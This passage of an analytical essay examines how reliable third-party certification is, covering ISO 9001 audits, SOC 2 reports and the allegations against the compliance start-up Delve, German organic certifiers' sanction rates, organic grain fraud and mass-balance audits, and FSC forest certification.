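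The survey does contain some evidence that companies got certified faster over time. Of those certified for more than ten years, 26 per cent said they took six months or less from deciding to adopt ISO 9001 to obtaining the certificate. Among those certified within the previous three years, the figure was 51 per cent. UNIDO found that companies with very short preparation tended to have poorer results on the visits. It doubts that a company can build a working system so quickly, because the company has to run the system for a while, audit it internally, correct any problems and hold a management review before the certifier arrives.

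More companies also came to rely on consultants. About 66 per cent of those certified for over ten years had used one, compared with 85 per cent of the most recently certified. Among companies that used a consultant, 22 per cent had the consultant write their quality manual, which the rules allow. In 6 per cent, or 30 companies, the consultant carried out the management review, which the standard reserves for senior managers. A few companies said their certifier had done their internal audits. The standard for certifiers forbids this, and an auditor who later checks those records is examining the certifier's own work.

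Over the same period, more companies said customer pressure was their main reason for adopting the standard. UNIDO argues that this pressure led companies to hurry and made their systems less effective. That is plausible, but the older group contains only companies that had kept their certificates for a decade, so careless ones may have already dropped out. Preparation may also have become faster because consultants and managers had learned how to do it. If weaker companies were joining, false passes could have increased without auditors becoming less strict.

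Interviews show more clearly how a company can satisfy an auditor without changing much. In *ISO Certificates as Organizational Degrees?* (2012), the management researcher Boiral compared certificates to academic degrees. In the accounts collected there, companies prepared for audits much as students cram for an exam. They worked hard on their records shortly beforehand and gave the system less attention once the auditor had gone. *Faking ISO 9001 in China* (2019), by Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral, examines outright pretence, in which a company obtains the certificate without really adopting the practices it is supposed to represent.

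A company that crams for an audit can fool an honest auditor, because the records exist and may be accurate for the weeks before the visit. Faking records usually works only if the auditor is easily deceived or willing to ignore it. More time on site might expose some fakes, but an unannounced visit would probably work better against cramming.

Interviews can't show how common either practice is, because researchers don't choose interviewees at random and people tend to remember the worst cases. Thirty people might describe last-minute paperwork in a market where nearly everyone does it or in one where few do. The UNIDO visits are a better guide to frequency, but a company that could stage an audit could probably also stage a one-day visit, so UNIDO's satisfactory results may include some staged systems.

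### How clients say they choose

The 604 companies in a survey backed by ISO and the accreditors' forum tended to deny that they had chosen their certifier because it was easy or cheap. If clients were shopping for easy audits, though, few would be likely to admit it to a survey with those backers. The companies said they cared about their certifier's reputation, particularly abroad, and about half had considered the recommendations of major customers. They also said accreditation mattered to them, though only 39 per cent could name any accreditor.

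Companies' answers about changing certifier are perhaps more informative, since they don't require confessing to anything. Three-quarters had never seriously considered changing. This suggests that *p*, the chance that strictness would lose a client, was low for most certifiers. But clients may have stayed because their audits were undemanding, and a company can also shop for leniency when it first picks a certifier. Some companies left the contract negotiations entirely to their consultant, who would probably know which certifiers were lenient even if the company didn't.

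None of this shows how common certifier shopping was. Records of companies that switched certifiers would be a better test. If companies tended to leave soon after a certifier reported serious problems, and their new certifiers then reported few, that would be good evidence of shopping, especially if a back-check found the problems still there.

Recent Chinese rules seem designed to make this kind of shopping harder. DQS's *Impact to Clients from QMS Certification Rules* (2025), a certifier's briefing for clients, explains that a company can't apply for ISO 9001 certification if a certifier has suspended or withdrawn its certificate in the past 12 months through the company's own fault. The company must have run its quality system for three months before applying, and it or another part of its group must pay the certifier directly, which stops a consultant from handling the fee. The rules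 address the haste and reliance on consultants found in the Asian survey, but they don't show how often Chinese companies had those problems.

### Audit days and business results

Some of the evidence favours the certifiers. A common complaint about ISO 9001 was that certifiers competed by cutting audit time. The IAF published a table of recommended auditor-days by company size, and allowed reductions of up to 30 per cent for simple operations. UNIDO compared the table with the auditor-days that clients reported. Companies with fewer than 25 employees received more days than the table recommended for a full audit. Larger companies received fewer, but the shortfall was generally within the permitted reduction. Average surveillance time met the minimum for every company size. Clients probably remember their auditor-days fairly well, since these largely determine what they pay.

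Yet assessors on the visits gave a 1 or 2 for the length of the initial audit at 20 per cent of companies. Both findings can be true because the comparison with the table used averages for each size of company. If two similar companies should each get four days but one gets six and the other two, the average is right but one audit is far too short. Assessors also considered how complex each company was, which the averages couldn't capture fully. Certifiers in general don't seem to have cut their audits below the permitted minimum, but some clients probably got too little time. Even an audit of the required length may miss faults on the factory floor if the auditor spends it all reading procedures.

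Clients and buyers were also largely satisfied with the standard itself. About 98 per cent of the companies surveyed called it a good or very good investment, and buyers generally rated certified suppliers above uncertified ones. A company that has spent months on certification may be reluctant to call it a waste, so measures that don't depend on opinion are more convincing.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that didn't. The adopters were more likely to survive, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, jobs and wages. Matching removes some of the differences between the two groups, but certification may not have caused the growth, since ambitious managers may both seek certification and expand their businesses.

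Even if the standard caused all of these gains, they would be only indirect evidence about the quality of the audits. A company can benefit from organising its work better, or from winning customers who insist on a certificate, whether or not its auditor would have noticed a serious breach. The prospect of an audit may still have made some companies organise their work properly. To measure the effect of stricter audits, researchers would need to compare similar companies whose certifiers differed in strictness.

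## Can buyers rely on SOC 2 reports?

A type 2 SOC 2 report shows a buyer far more of the audit than an ISO 9001 certificate does, so a careful buyer should be harder to fool. But the extra detail helps only if the buyer reads the report and the auditor really did the tests it lists. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, of mass-producing SOC 2 reports with the auditors' conclusions already filled in.

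### What the auditor vouches for

As companies moved their data to outside suppliers, they wanted assurance that the suppliers' systems were reliable. Suppliers had been making do with reports designed for controls over financial reporting, according to a presentation from the University of Waterloo (2025). SOC reports date from 2011. SOC 2 is now so well known that the company behind AIUC-1 markets its standard as a SOC 2 for AI agents.

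The client decides what the auditor examines. A SOC 2 report can cover any combination of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. If a payroll company has its auditor examine only security, its customers get no assurance that the system will be running on payday or will calculate wages correctly. The client also defines the boundary of the system and lists the controls, often with an adviser's help. Two companies can therefore both advertise a SOC 2 report even though auditors examined far more of one than of the other.

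In a type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A type 2 report adds an opinion on whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. Suppose a company's rule is that employees lose access to customer data the day they leave. For a type 1 report, the auditor might check that the rule and a workable procedure exist. For a type 2 report, the auditor would also sample people who left during the period and check when each lost access.

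| Part of a type 2 report | Who is responsible for it |
|---|---|
| Opinion on the controls | The auditor |
| Signed statement that the report is accurate | The client |
| Description of the company and its system | The client |
| List of controls | The client |
| Tests of each control, and their results | The auditor |
| Other information, such as reasons for a failed control | The client |

Without the auditor's tests, a SOC 2 report would be little more than the client's own account of itself. In *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (Journal of Accountancy), AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki explains that SOC 2 is meant to give the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. She adds that state law reserves the work for licensed accountants. The Delaware Code, for example, counts any examination under the AICPA's attestation standards as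 an "attest" service. The auditor can use evidence collected by the client or its software, but must decide how much testing the risks require and whether the evidence is complete and genuine.

### How software vendors came between client and auditor

Clients used to send their auditors dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. Compliance software now connects to the client's systems and gathers the evidence in one place, where the auditor can collect it directly. Software vendors also supply standard policies, lists of controls and reminders about unfinished tasks.

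Automated checks can improve an audit as well as make it cheaper. An auditor working by hand might check whether 25 employees use two-step login, while software can check every employee every day. But software is less useful for controls that leave no digital trace, such as whether managers think seriously about risk, and it can't monitor a server that nobody connected to it. In Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments*, a partner at the accounting firm warns against relying too heavily on these tools. Accounting Today's *SOC 2 reports reimagined from burden to business enabler* argues, by contrast, that auditors who avoid the tools to keep the work "hard" miss a chance to offer clients something more valuable than paperwork.

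The vendors' influence over who does the audit is more worrying than their software. *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026) reports that there are dozens of vendors and that they dominate online searches for SOC 2 services. Most aren't accounting firms and can't sign a report, so some have built networks of auditors, often small firms, and refer clients to them. Linford & Co's *AICPA FAQs on SOC 2 Automation Tools* explains that some sell "bundled audits", in which an affiliated firm uses the vendor's tool to produce a low-cost report. Others own the auditor. Thoropass, for example, combines compliance software with its own accounting practice, and its customers report finishing SOC 2 audits up to 60 per cent faster, according to YesPress' *Thoropass*, a promotional profile.

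The result is a productized audit, sold as a standard package with a fixed scope, method and timetable that many firms can deliver. Standardising how evidence reaches the auditor saves labour and needn't affect judgement. Standardising the number of tests, the deadline or the fee is riskier, because those should depend on what the auditor finds. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists contract terms that can threaten an auditor's independence, including a fee set by the vendor, a fixed completion date, a ban on criticising the vendor and a requirement to pay the vendor for access to evidence. Promising clients a "100% pass rate" may also break the profession's advertising rules.

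Referrals also weaken one of the main arguments for trusting large auditors, which is that an auditor with many clients can afford to lose one. Suppose an auditor gets all 300 of its clients each year from one vendor, and each client is worth $500 in profit. If the auditor fails one client and that client leaves, the auditor loses $500. But the vendor's sales pitch may depend on nobody failing, and if the vendor reacts by sending its clients elsewhere, the auditor loses $150,000 a year.

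### The case against Delve

Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023, promising that AI would get companies through SOC 2 and similar standards in days. Investors valued the company at $300 million in July 2025, and by January 2026 it claimed more than 1,000 customers, according to *The Delve Scandal*, Sherry's report for the business magazine Inc.

In late December 2025, a few hundred Delve clients received an anonymous email. The sender claimed that Delve had left a spreadsheet of client reports open to the public and that Delve was writing the reports itself. Delve's chief executive admitted the leak, blamed it on human error, and said the spreadsheet linked to draft reports. He called the other claims false and assured clients that their reports were valid.

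On 18 March 2026, a writer using the name DeepDelver published an analysis of the leaked files. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) claimed to work for one of Delve's clients and to have compared notes with people at several others. The files included 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them type 2. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the 494 reports, and an ungrammatical sentence about security policies appeared in 492.

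Delve replied on 20 March that most compliance software offers clients a fixed set of controls, so some overlap is normal. It called its templates starting points that clients were responsible for correcting. This reasonably explains part of the similarity. Both repeated sentences came from the system description, which is the client's responsibility. Small software companies that rent servers from the same few suppliers will also have many of the same controls. A company that copies its description is careless, but its auditor may still have tested the controls.

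Delve's explanation is much less convincing for the auditors' test results. In all 259 type 2 reports, the auditor supposedly couldn't test the same four controls because nothing had happened to trigger them. That would mean no client had suffered a security incident, made significant changes to key staff or lost a customer. Even if each company had only a 2 per cent chance of losing a customer during the period, the chance that none of them did would be about 1 in 190. The fourth control was cyber insurance, which the auditor could have checked by asking to see the policy, whether or not there had been an incident.

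DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the auditor's tests, results and opinion, even though the client had not yet described its company. Some rows of the spreadsheet held meaningless test entries such as "sdf", and these had produced reports too. One draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and another firm's licence number under the opinion.

The signed reports are the crucial evidence, because an auditor could have done the work after the drafts were prepared and replaced the text. DeepDelver says the signed reports matched the completed drafts except for the auditor's digital signature, but gives examples from only a couple of companies. If most of them do match, it is very hard to believe that the auditors did their own testing. Someone with access to all the signed reports and the auditors' working papers could find out fairly quickly whether they did.

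The claim about the choice of auditor is harder to check. DeepDelver estimates that over six months more than 99 per cent of Delve's clients used either Accorp, mainly for SOC 2, or Gradient, for the information security standard ISO 27001. The article calls both firms Indian "certification mills" with no real presence in the United States. Delve replied that clients could choose any auditor, and that the firms in its network were independent, accredited and also used by other compliance platforms. The spreadsheet can't confirm the 99 per cent figure because it was titled "Ongoing Accorp audits" and would leave out most other firms' work. An auditor's licence and testing are also better evidence of audit quality than its location.

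The prices suggest that some audits may involve little work. Delve first asked DeepDelver's employer for $15,000 for SOC 2 alone, then accepted $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. DeepDelver also reports that a director of Gradient offered to arrange both audits for less than $2,000. Even at $25 an hour, that would pay for fewer than 80 hours of work on the two audits combined.

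Further accusations followed in late March. According to the blog Development Corporate, they included a recording in which Delve's chief executive asks an employee whether Accorp looks at Delve's platform at all. The question would be damaging if the recording is genuine and he meant it seriously, but the blog's second-hand account isn't enough to confirm either.

### What Delve and others have conceded

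By early April Delve had lost the support of Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it. Delve's chief operating officer announced that the two had "parted ways". Hills reports in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that Y Combinator's head, Garry Tan, confirmed it had asked Delve to leave over a breakdown of trust. This shows that a well-informed backer had lost confidence in the founders, but it isn't a finding of fraud, since an investor can withdraw on much weaker evidence than a regulator would need.

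The founders continued to deny the accusations and on 3 April blamed a coordinated smear campaign, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* reports that they did concede that Delve had grown too fast and fallen short. Delve removed audit firms from its network and offered clients free re-audits. A company might do this because its auditors had tested nothing, or because its clients doubted that any testing had been done.

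Some of the more useful evidence comes from a named Delve client, Wispr Flow, which makes dictation software. It audited itself after the accusations and found gaps between its policies and its practices. The audit was not independent, and even well-run companies have some gaps, but the finding supports the claim that Delve's process could leave problems in place. Another client, Bland, said it was hiring an independent auditor to review its controls.

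The AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it doesn't name, and no state board of accountancy appears to have announced a conclusion. In May, *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) still described the allegations as unproven, even though Chio's company sells software for assessing suppliers and gains if buyers lose faith in SOC 2.

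### What peer review can catch

Accounting firms that perform SOC 2 examinations must undergo peer review, usually every three years. The firm normally chooses and pays the accountant who reviews it, whereas the PCAOB sends its own staff to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

In May 2026 the AICPA advised comparing about five SOC 2 files from firms that show warning signs. This would almost certainly expose a firm that copies most of its work. If four in five of a firm's files came from a template, a random sample of five would have a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least two copies. If only one in five came from a template, the chance would be about 26 per cent.

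Reviewers will probably have more trouble with invented evidence. They examine the auditor's file and don't repeat the audit at the client, so convincing minutes of a board meeting that never took place could fool both the auditor and the reviewer. Peer review also misses firms that never enrolled. Pawlicki says that unenrolled accountants and unlicensed people who sign fraudulent reports are breaking state law, but somebody has to notice them before a state board can act. Firms prone to rubber-stamping reports may therefore be the least likely to be reviewed.

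An enrolled firm may face fairly mild consequences for bad work. The reviewer may record a deficiency, and the firm may have to improve its quality procedures or let an outsider review completed engagements. State boards have more power because they control the licence to practise. *Tips for Investigating Alleged Audit Violations* (2018), from NASBA, the association of state boards, describes training on how boards can investigate violations found through peer review.

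The AICPA has been aware of the software problem for years. It issued its first questions and answers on SOC 2 tools in June 2021, well before Delve existed. Its response became much more active in 2026:

- On 31 March it published new guidance on the tools, AICPA's *FAQs* (2026).
- On 13 April it followed this with advice on business deals between auditors and vendors, AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026).
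- From 1 June its staff planned to identify upcoming peer reviews of firms with SOC 2 clients and contact the reviewers early, according to the Journal of Accountancy.
- It is continuing a programme in which a specialist checks whether a peer reviewer reached the right conclusion about a particular engagement.

The AICPA is also considering a "SOC Quality Center", which could give participating firms a badge of quality. Most of these measures are advice or closer checking. Neither the AICPA nor any state board appears to have announced penalties in 2025 or 2026 specifically for low-cost SOC 2 work, although disciplinary cases can take years. The planned contact with reviewers may work better than more guidance, because a firm that knowingly skips testing won't learn much from another document about standards.

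### Is Delve an outlier?

Complaints about copied reports started before the Delve article. In the *Journal of Accountancy*'s February feature, Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said that any five reports from some high-volume providers would be identical apart from the client's logo. By June, Kelly (2026) had warned company directors about "SOC audit mills" in *Boardroom*. In an August press release, *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), the compliance firm RISCPoint complained about auditors with financial stakes in the platforms whose controls they certify.

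Schellman and RISCPoint have a commercial interest in this criticism, because cheap reports take business from firms that charge more. Pawlicki believes most service companies hire credible auditors and most auditors use the software properly, but gives no figures. The AICPA also has an interest, because it owns the SOC 2 name.

Delve said in its defence that the auditors in its network also work for other compliance platforms, which is one of the better reasons to suspect a wider problem. If that is true, and if those auditors signed reports without testing, clients of the other platforms may also hold worthless reports. Both conditions are uncertain, but state boards could check the second from the auditors' files.

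Complete fabrication is probably rare, and milder leniency is probably more common. A vendor can write the auditor's conclusions in advance only if people at both companies risk their careers. Checklist drift, in which an auditor accepts the vendor's standard tests and finishes by the vendor's deadline, requires no conspiracy, and the auditor might think of it as efficiency.

Buyers have done little to discourage either. DeepDelver admits that the writer's own employer adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate, gave potential customers false answers about its security and kept quiet. Quite a few large customers never looked at its SOC 2 report. Others asked for the latest risk assessment or the results of a penetration test that had never taken place, and the company lost several sales while it struggled to answer. Those buyers protected themselves by asking, since the report alone would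 have misled them.

To judge a SOC 2 report, a buyer can start with the tests it describes. If they have little to do with the product, or the auditor relied mostly on what managers said, the report deserves little weight. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) suggests asking whether the auditor designed the tests, whether it has business ties to the software vendor and how many clients it audits in a year. A buyer can also ask for the records behind a few important controls, though this takes time and a small customer may not have the bargaining power to insist on it.

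To estimate how common bad reports are, researchers would need a random sample of signed type 2 reports from many auditors. They should compare the test results and give less weight to the lists of controls, which can be alike for innocent reasons. If Delve is an outlier, copied results should cluster in a handful of firms. If referrals are the problem, auditors should find fewer faults at clients referred by a vendor than at similar clients that came to them directly. Good software might produce the same difference by helping clients fix faults before the audit, so a second auditor would have to retest some controls in both groups. The AICPA could provide a rougher answer sooner by publishing the share of SOC 2 engagements that fail peer review, with separate figures for firms that issue hundreds of reports a year.

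## Do organic certifiers apply one standard equally strictly?

In Germany, competing private certifiers inspect thousands of organic farms under the same public rule and report their sanctions to the government. Researchers can therefore check whether a farm's chance of a penalty depends on who inspects it, a comparison they can't make for SOC 2. Strict auditors can't prevent all organic fraud alone, because a farm can honestly pass its inspection and still sell grain grown elsewhere.

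### A quality that buyers can't see

Zorn, Lippert and Dabbert (2010) note in *Analyse der Kontroll- und Sanktionshäufigkeiten großer Öko-Kontrollstellen in Deutschland* that much of what makes wheat organic is how farmers grow it, which nobody can check in the finished product. Laboratory tests can find some banned substances, but German certifiers took only about five samples per 1,000 businesses in 2006. Buyers pay more for organic food, so sellers can profit by passing off ordinary grain as organic.

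Jahn, Schramm and Spiller (2005), in *The Reliability of Certification*, see the same risk of mislabelling in fair trade and animal welfare labels, which also make claims about a process. They found signs of price wars among certifiers and considerable differences in performance. Their proposed remedies include making auditors less dependent on clients, increasing auditors' liability and giving them more reputation to lose.

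EU law lets each member state choose between government inspectors and supervised private certifiers. Germany chose private certifiers, and 15 state authorities now supervise 17 of them, according to the German agriculture ministry's page *Control*. A certifier must inspect every business at least once a year. The business pays its certifier and can switch to another fairly easily.

Honest farms need strict certifiers, because fraud undermines the label they depend on. But as Zorn and colleagues point out, an honest farm that pays extra for a thorough inspection achieves little if dishonest farms can go to a laxer, cheaper certifier. In a later paper, *Supervising a system of approved private control bodies for certification* (2012), they use a game-theoretic model to argue that private certification needs supervision to prevent adverse selection, in which careless certifiers win business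 from careful ones.

### A fourteenfold difference in sanctions

The 2010 study used figures that Germany had reported to the European Commission for 2006 and covered the nine largest certifiers, each with at least 1,000 businesses. A severe sanction required a business to remove the organic label from a batch or stop selling organic products for a time. The nine certifiers imposed 94 severe sanctions, or about 4 per 1,000 businesses, but the rate ranged from 0.88 at one certifier to 12.17 at another.

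The highest and lowest rates are less reliable than they look because four of the nine certifiers had imposed five or fewer severe sanctions. Still, the certifier with the highest rate differed significantly from each of the other eight. Among those eight, only one pair differed by more than chance would easily explain.

Certifiers that found more breaches didn't generally punish more severely. Of the nine certifiers, the one that recorded the most breaches, 1.37 per business, imposed only 2 severe sanctions per 1,000. The certifier with the highest sanction rate recorded just 0.70 breaches per business.

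A high sanction rate might mean that a certifier's clients committed more breaches, that its inspectors were better at finding them, or that it punished the same breach more harshly. The 2006 data couldn't separate these explanations. Certifiers with the same sanction rate can also differ in audit quality. Suppose 5 per cent of one certifier's clients are in serious breach and its audit quality is 0.8, while 10 per cent of another's are in breach and its audit quality is 0.4. Each sanctions 4 per cent of its clients, but the first misses serious breaches by 1 per cent of its clients and the second by 6 per cent.

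*Economic analysis of organic certification systems* (Zorn, 2012) again found significant differences between certifiers, using official records that covered more years (2006 to 2008). But the records left key terms undefined, and the definitions seemed to change over time, so an authority using the figures to supervise certifiers could see that they differed but still couldn't tell which were lenient.

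### Comparing similar farms

A later study, Zorn and Dabbert's *Risikobasierte Zertifizierung im ökologischen Landbau*, had much better data. It combined the records of five certifiers for 2009 and 2010, covering more than two-thirds of Germany's organic farms. Its definition of a severe sanction was broader and included formal warnings as well as the loss of the organic label on a batch. On average, 6.4 per cent of farms received a severe sanction each year.

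| Certifier | Farms with a severe sanction | Farms with a formal warning | Farms that lost the label on a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.9 per cent | 2.8 per cent | 0.17 per cent |
| B | 4.6 per cent | 4.1 per cent | 0.60 per cent |
| C | 9.3 per cent | 9.2 per cent | 0.14 per cent |
| D | 4.1 per cent | 3.8 per cent | 0.31 per cent |
| E | 8.6 per cent | 8.5 per cent | 0.14 per cent |

Some of the gap reflects different clients. Certifier A, for example, inspected many traditional orchards, which certifiers generally consider low-risk. Zorn and Dabbert therefore used logistic regression to compare farms with similar characteristics, including their size, crops and livestock. The model estimates the probability of a severe sanction as

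*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ))

Each *x* is a characteristic of the farm, such as whether it keeps cattle, and each β measures how strongly that characteristic affects the odds. Adding an *x* that equals 1 for clients of certifier C and 0 for everyone else shows whether C differs from the others after adjusting for the type of farm.

Certifiers differed in how likely they were to impose severe sanctions. In *Organic controls in Germany*, a poster on the same data, Zorn, Lippert and Dabbert report a coefficient of 0.53 for certifier C, which multiplies the odds of a severe sanction by about 1.7. A farm with a 5 per cent chance of a severe sanction at the other certifiers would have a chance of about 8 per cent at C. Certifiers A, B and D were less likely than the rest to impose severe sanctions, and E was more likely.

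When Zorn and Dabbert also controlled for severe sanctions in the previous year, certifier A no longer differed significantly from the others. A may still be lenient, because a lenient certifier would have imposed few sanctions in the previous year too. The adjustment may therefore remove part of the difference they were looking for.

The regression also can't control for factors the certifiers didn't record, such as a farmer's training, finances or honesty. The models explained little of the variation in sanctions, which suggests important factors were missing. If dishonest farmers sought out lenient certifiers, those certifiers would have had more breaches to find, so the gap in sanctions would understate the gap in strictness.

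It isn't clear which certifiers were strictest. C and E gave the most formal warnings but were the least likely to remove the organic label from a batch, while B removed it about four times as often as they did. Certifiers told the researchers that authorities gave conflicting instructions. For example, when a farm had already sold a product containing a critical share of non-organic ingredients, some cases ended in a formal warning and others in the loss of the label. Counting both penalties as severe avoids part of this problem, but a certifier that handled the same breach with a follow-up visit would still look more lenient.

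The supervising authority probably also mattered. Similar farms were less likely to receive a severe sanction in Baden-Württemberg and Rhineland-Palatinate than elsewhere. Bavaria had a catalogue that prescribed a sanction for each breach, and its authority still checks how private certifiers inspect and punish, according to Bayerischer Agrarbericht's *Kontrolle im ökologischen Landbau* (2024). Germany introduced a national catalogue in 2012, after the period studied, so the differences may have narrowed since.

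Inspectors working for the same certifier also differed. Zorn and Dabbert examined 49 of the busiest inspectors and found that 23 had sanction rates significantly different from those of their colleagues. Chance would account for only about five, even at the lenient 10 per cent significance threshold they used. Every certifier had some inspectors who were more likely to report a severe breach and some who were less likely. Part of this could be because certifiers may have sent certain inspectors to riskier farms. Still, reducing the number of certifiers would probably not be enough to make inspections uniform.

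Certifiers' expectations can also distort the records. They visit farms they consider risky more often, so they find more breaches there. One certifier had assumed that orchards were low-risk, but found they were riskier than it had thought after it changed its inspections.

The German evidence makes it fairly likely that different certifiers treated similar farms differently, but it doesn't show that competition was the cause. As with ISO 9001, testing that would require records of clients that switched certifier.

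### How Randy Constant sold ordinary grain as organic

Constant, a Missouri farmer, owned two businesses, according to Feed Strategy's *Sentences handed down to 4 in US organic fraud scheme*. One was a farm company certified to grow organic corn and soybeans in Missouri and Nebraska. The other was an Iowa brokerage that sold grain labelled as organic.

Constant's fraud relied mostly on buying non-organic crops from other farmers and selling them through his brokerage at organic prices. Purchased grain made up the "significant majority" of the roughly $140 million loss figure, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chillicothe Man Pleads Guilty* (2020). Zeeb's *Missouri farmer charged in $140M organic grain fraud scheme* (2019) reports that at least 90 per cent of the crops were non-organic and that Constant deceived at least ten customers between 2010 and mid-2017.

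Constant pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2018, and a court sentenced him to more than ten years in prison. Three Nebraska farmers who had supplied him also received prison sentences, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison*.

The yearly farm inspection was the wrong check for this fraud. An inspector could have walked every certified field, tested the soil and correctly found nothing wrong, because most of the false grain had never grown there. The fraud could have happened even under a strict certifier. The control of volumes failed, since nobody stopped the two businesses from selling at least ten times as much grain as was really organic.

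In St. Louis Public Radio's *Missouri Farmer Pleads Guilty*, Mark Kastel of the Cornucopia Institute, an organic industry watchdog, said the fraud ended only when buyers found that the grain tested positive for genetic modification. The test worked because organic rules forbid genetically modified seed, which most American corn and soybean farmers use. It wouldn't have caught conventional grain grown from unmodified seed.

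### Why separate inspections can't catch overselling

Suppose a certified farm grows 40,000 bushels of organic soybeans. It sells 40,000 bushels to each of ten buyers and sends each one a copy of its certificate. The farm's inspector finds no problems in the fields. The buyers' inspectors find a genuine certificate and an invoice for an amount the farm could plausibly have grown. The farm and all ten buyers pass inspection, even though 360,000 of the 400,000 bushels sold could not have come from the farm.

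A mass-balance audit can catch this by adding up what entered and left the business over a period:

opening stock + harvest + purchases = sales + closing stock + losses

With no stocks, purchases or losses, the left side is 40,000 bushels and the right side is 400,000. The farmer can hide the gap by leaving nine of the sales out of the books or by inventing purchases from other organic farms. A certifier has to compare the farm's books with its buyers' books to expose the hidden sales, and with the supposed suppliers' books to expose the invented purchases.

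Those records may be with other certifiers. If 17 certifiers had equal shares of the market and businesses traded at random, the buyer and seller would have the same certifier about 6 per cent of the time. With five certifiers, it would be 20 per cent. Adding certifiers therefore makes this kind of fraud harder to detect, even if all of them are strict, unless they share records.

### Soybeans that became organic at sea

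Imports add further gaps, because the farm, the exporter and the buyer may be in different countries. In 2017 The Washington Post traced 36 million pounds of soybeans that left Ukraine as an ordinary crop, passed through Turkey and reached California labelled as organic. The new label raised the cargo's value by about $4 million, or 11 cents a pound.

The cargo's earlier records described ordinary soybeans, and later ones described organic soybeans. An inspector at the American buyer would have had little reason to object without tracing the cargo back to records from before the label changed. The United States also didn't yet require an import certificate for every organic shipment, so cargo could arrive without a certifier having vouched for that shipment.

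### What the American rule changed

The Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule addresses these gaps more directly than stricter farm inspections would. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) published it in January 2023, and businesses had to comply from 19 March 2024. Many brokers and traders could previously handle organic goods without being certified. According to USDA's *Strengthening Organic Enforcement*, a summary of the proposal, the proposal was meant to exempt fewer types of business from certification and to require an electronic certificate for all organic imports.

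Certifiers must now do a mass-balance audit at every annual inspection and trace products back to the previous certified business in the supply chain, as Hogan Lovells' *USDA issues final rule strengthening oversight and enforcement of its organic regulations* explains. For a brokerage like Constant's, the trace should lead to the farms that supposedly supplied the grain. The Federal Register's *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023) also requires bulk containers to carry labels linking them to their records, and certifiers to tell the USDA when they open a new office.

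The rule requires certifiers to inspect at least 5 per cent of their clients unannounced each year. At that minimum, if certifiers chose clients at random, a fraudulent business would have only about a 30 per cent chance of a surprise visit in seven years, roughly as long as Constant's scheme lasted. The large German certifiers made about 14 unannounced visits per 100 businesses in 2006. American certifiers can improve the odds by concentrating on risky clients, but a surprise visit to a field still wouldn't reveal grain bought elsewhere.

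Evidence on whether the USDA's Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule works is limited. In February 2025 Jennifer Tucker, who runs the USDA's organic programme, said that up to 95 per cent of incoming import certificates were valid and that the rule had "really closed the gap" on shipments without certificates. *Organic farmers, certifiers express concerns about USDA Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule* (2025), the Organic & Non-GMO Report article that quotes her, also reports worries among the farmers and certifiers who have to comply.

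Tucker's figure suggests that importers are using the new system, which should make it harder to bring in cargo with no organic paperwork. It is much weaker evidence about fraud. The figure is a maximum ("up to" 95 per cent), and there is no comparable figure from before the rule. A certificate can also be valid even if the grain is not organic, because a supplier may have deceived the foreign certifier that issued it. The USDA could learn more by picking shipments at random, tracing them back to the fields and comparing the tonnage on all the certificates with what those fields could have grown.

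## Have forest certifiers caught the breaches that matter?

As with organic grain, someone has to check both how the owner manages the forest and whether timber sold under the label came from that forest. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) has a separate certificate for each check. It publishes the forest audit reports, which show that auditors find many breaches that are cheap to fix and that some certifiers report far more breaches than others.

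### One certificate for the forest, another for the wood

A forest management certificate covers a defined area under one manager, or a group of such areas. The standard has ten principles on matters such as workers' rights, indigenous peoples, logging volumes and places of high conservation value. A chain-of-custody certificate covers a company further down the supply chain, such as a paper maker, and lets it use the FSC label if it buys enough wood from certified forests. FSC doesn't publish audit results for chain of custody (Isman, 2024, *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification*), so researchers have mostly studied forest management certificates.

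A chain-of-custody certificate can also mean less than buyers assume. A company can advertise its certificate without handling any certified wood, according to *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*, an article by Earthsight, a group that investigates illegal logging. In 2022 a motion to stop this won 69 per cent of the vote among FSC's members but failed. Motions need a majority in each of FSC's three chambers (economic, environmental and social), and 74 per cent of the economic chamber voted against this one.

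Certifiers need accreditation for specific types of certificate and specific countries. Assurance Services International (ASI), which FSC owns but doesn't run day to day, used to accredit every certifier. FSC's *Public consultation on the general requirements for certification bodies and related procedures* (2025) explains that ASI now accredits only certifiers based outside the European Economic Area and the UK. In those areas, national accreditors take part in accreditation because of European accreditation law, and ASI remains FSC's "global assurance provider". When someone asked whether the national accreditors would all apply FSC's rules the same way, FSC replied that this was beyond the scope of the revision.

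When auditors find a breach, they issue a corrective action request, which tells the manager what to change to get or keep the certificate. A minor breach left uncorrected for a year becomes a major one. If auditors find one to four major breaches, the certifier checks after three months and suspends the certificate unless the manager has corrected them. If they find five or more in one audit, the certifier must suspend it. An auditor who finds five major breaches therefore has a reason to record only four, and researchers could check whether suspiciously many audits report exactly four.

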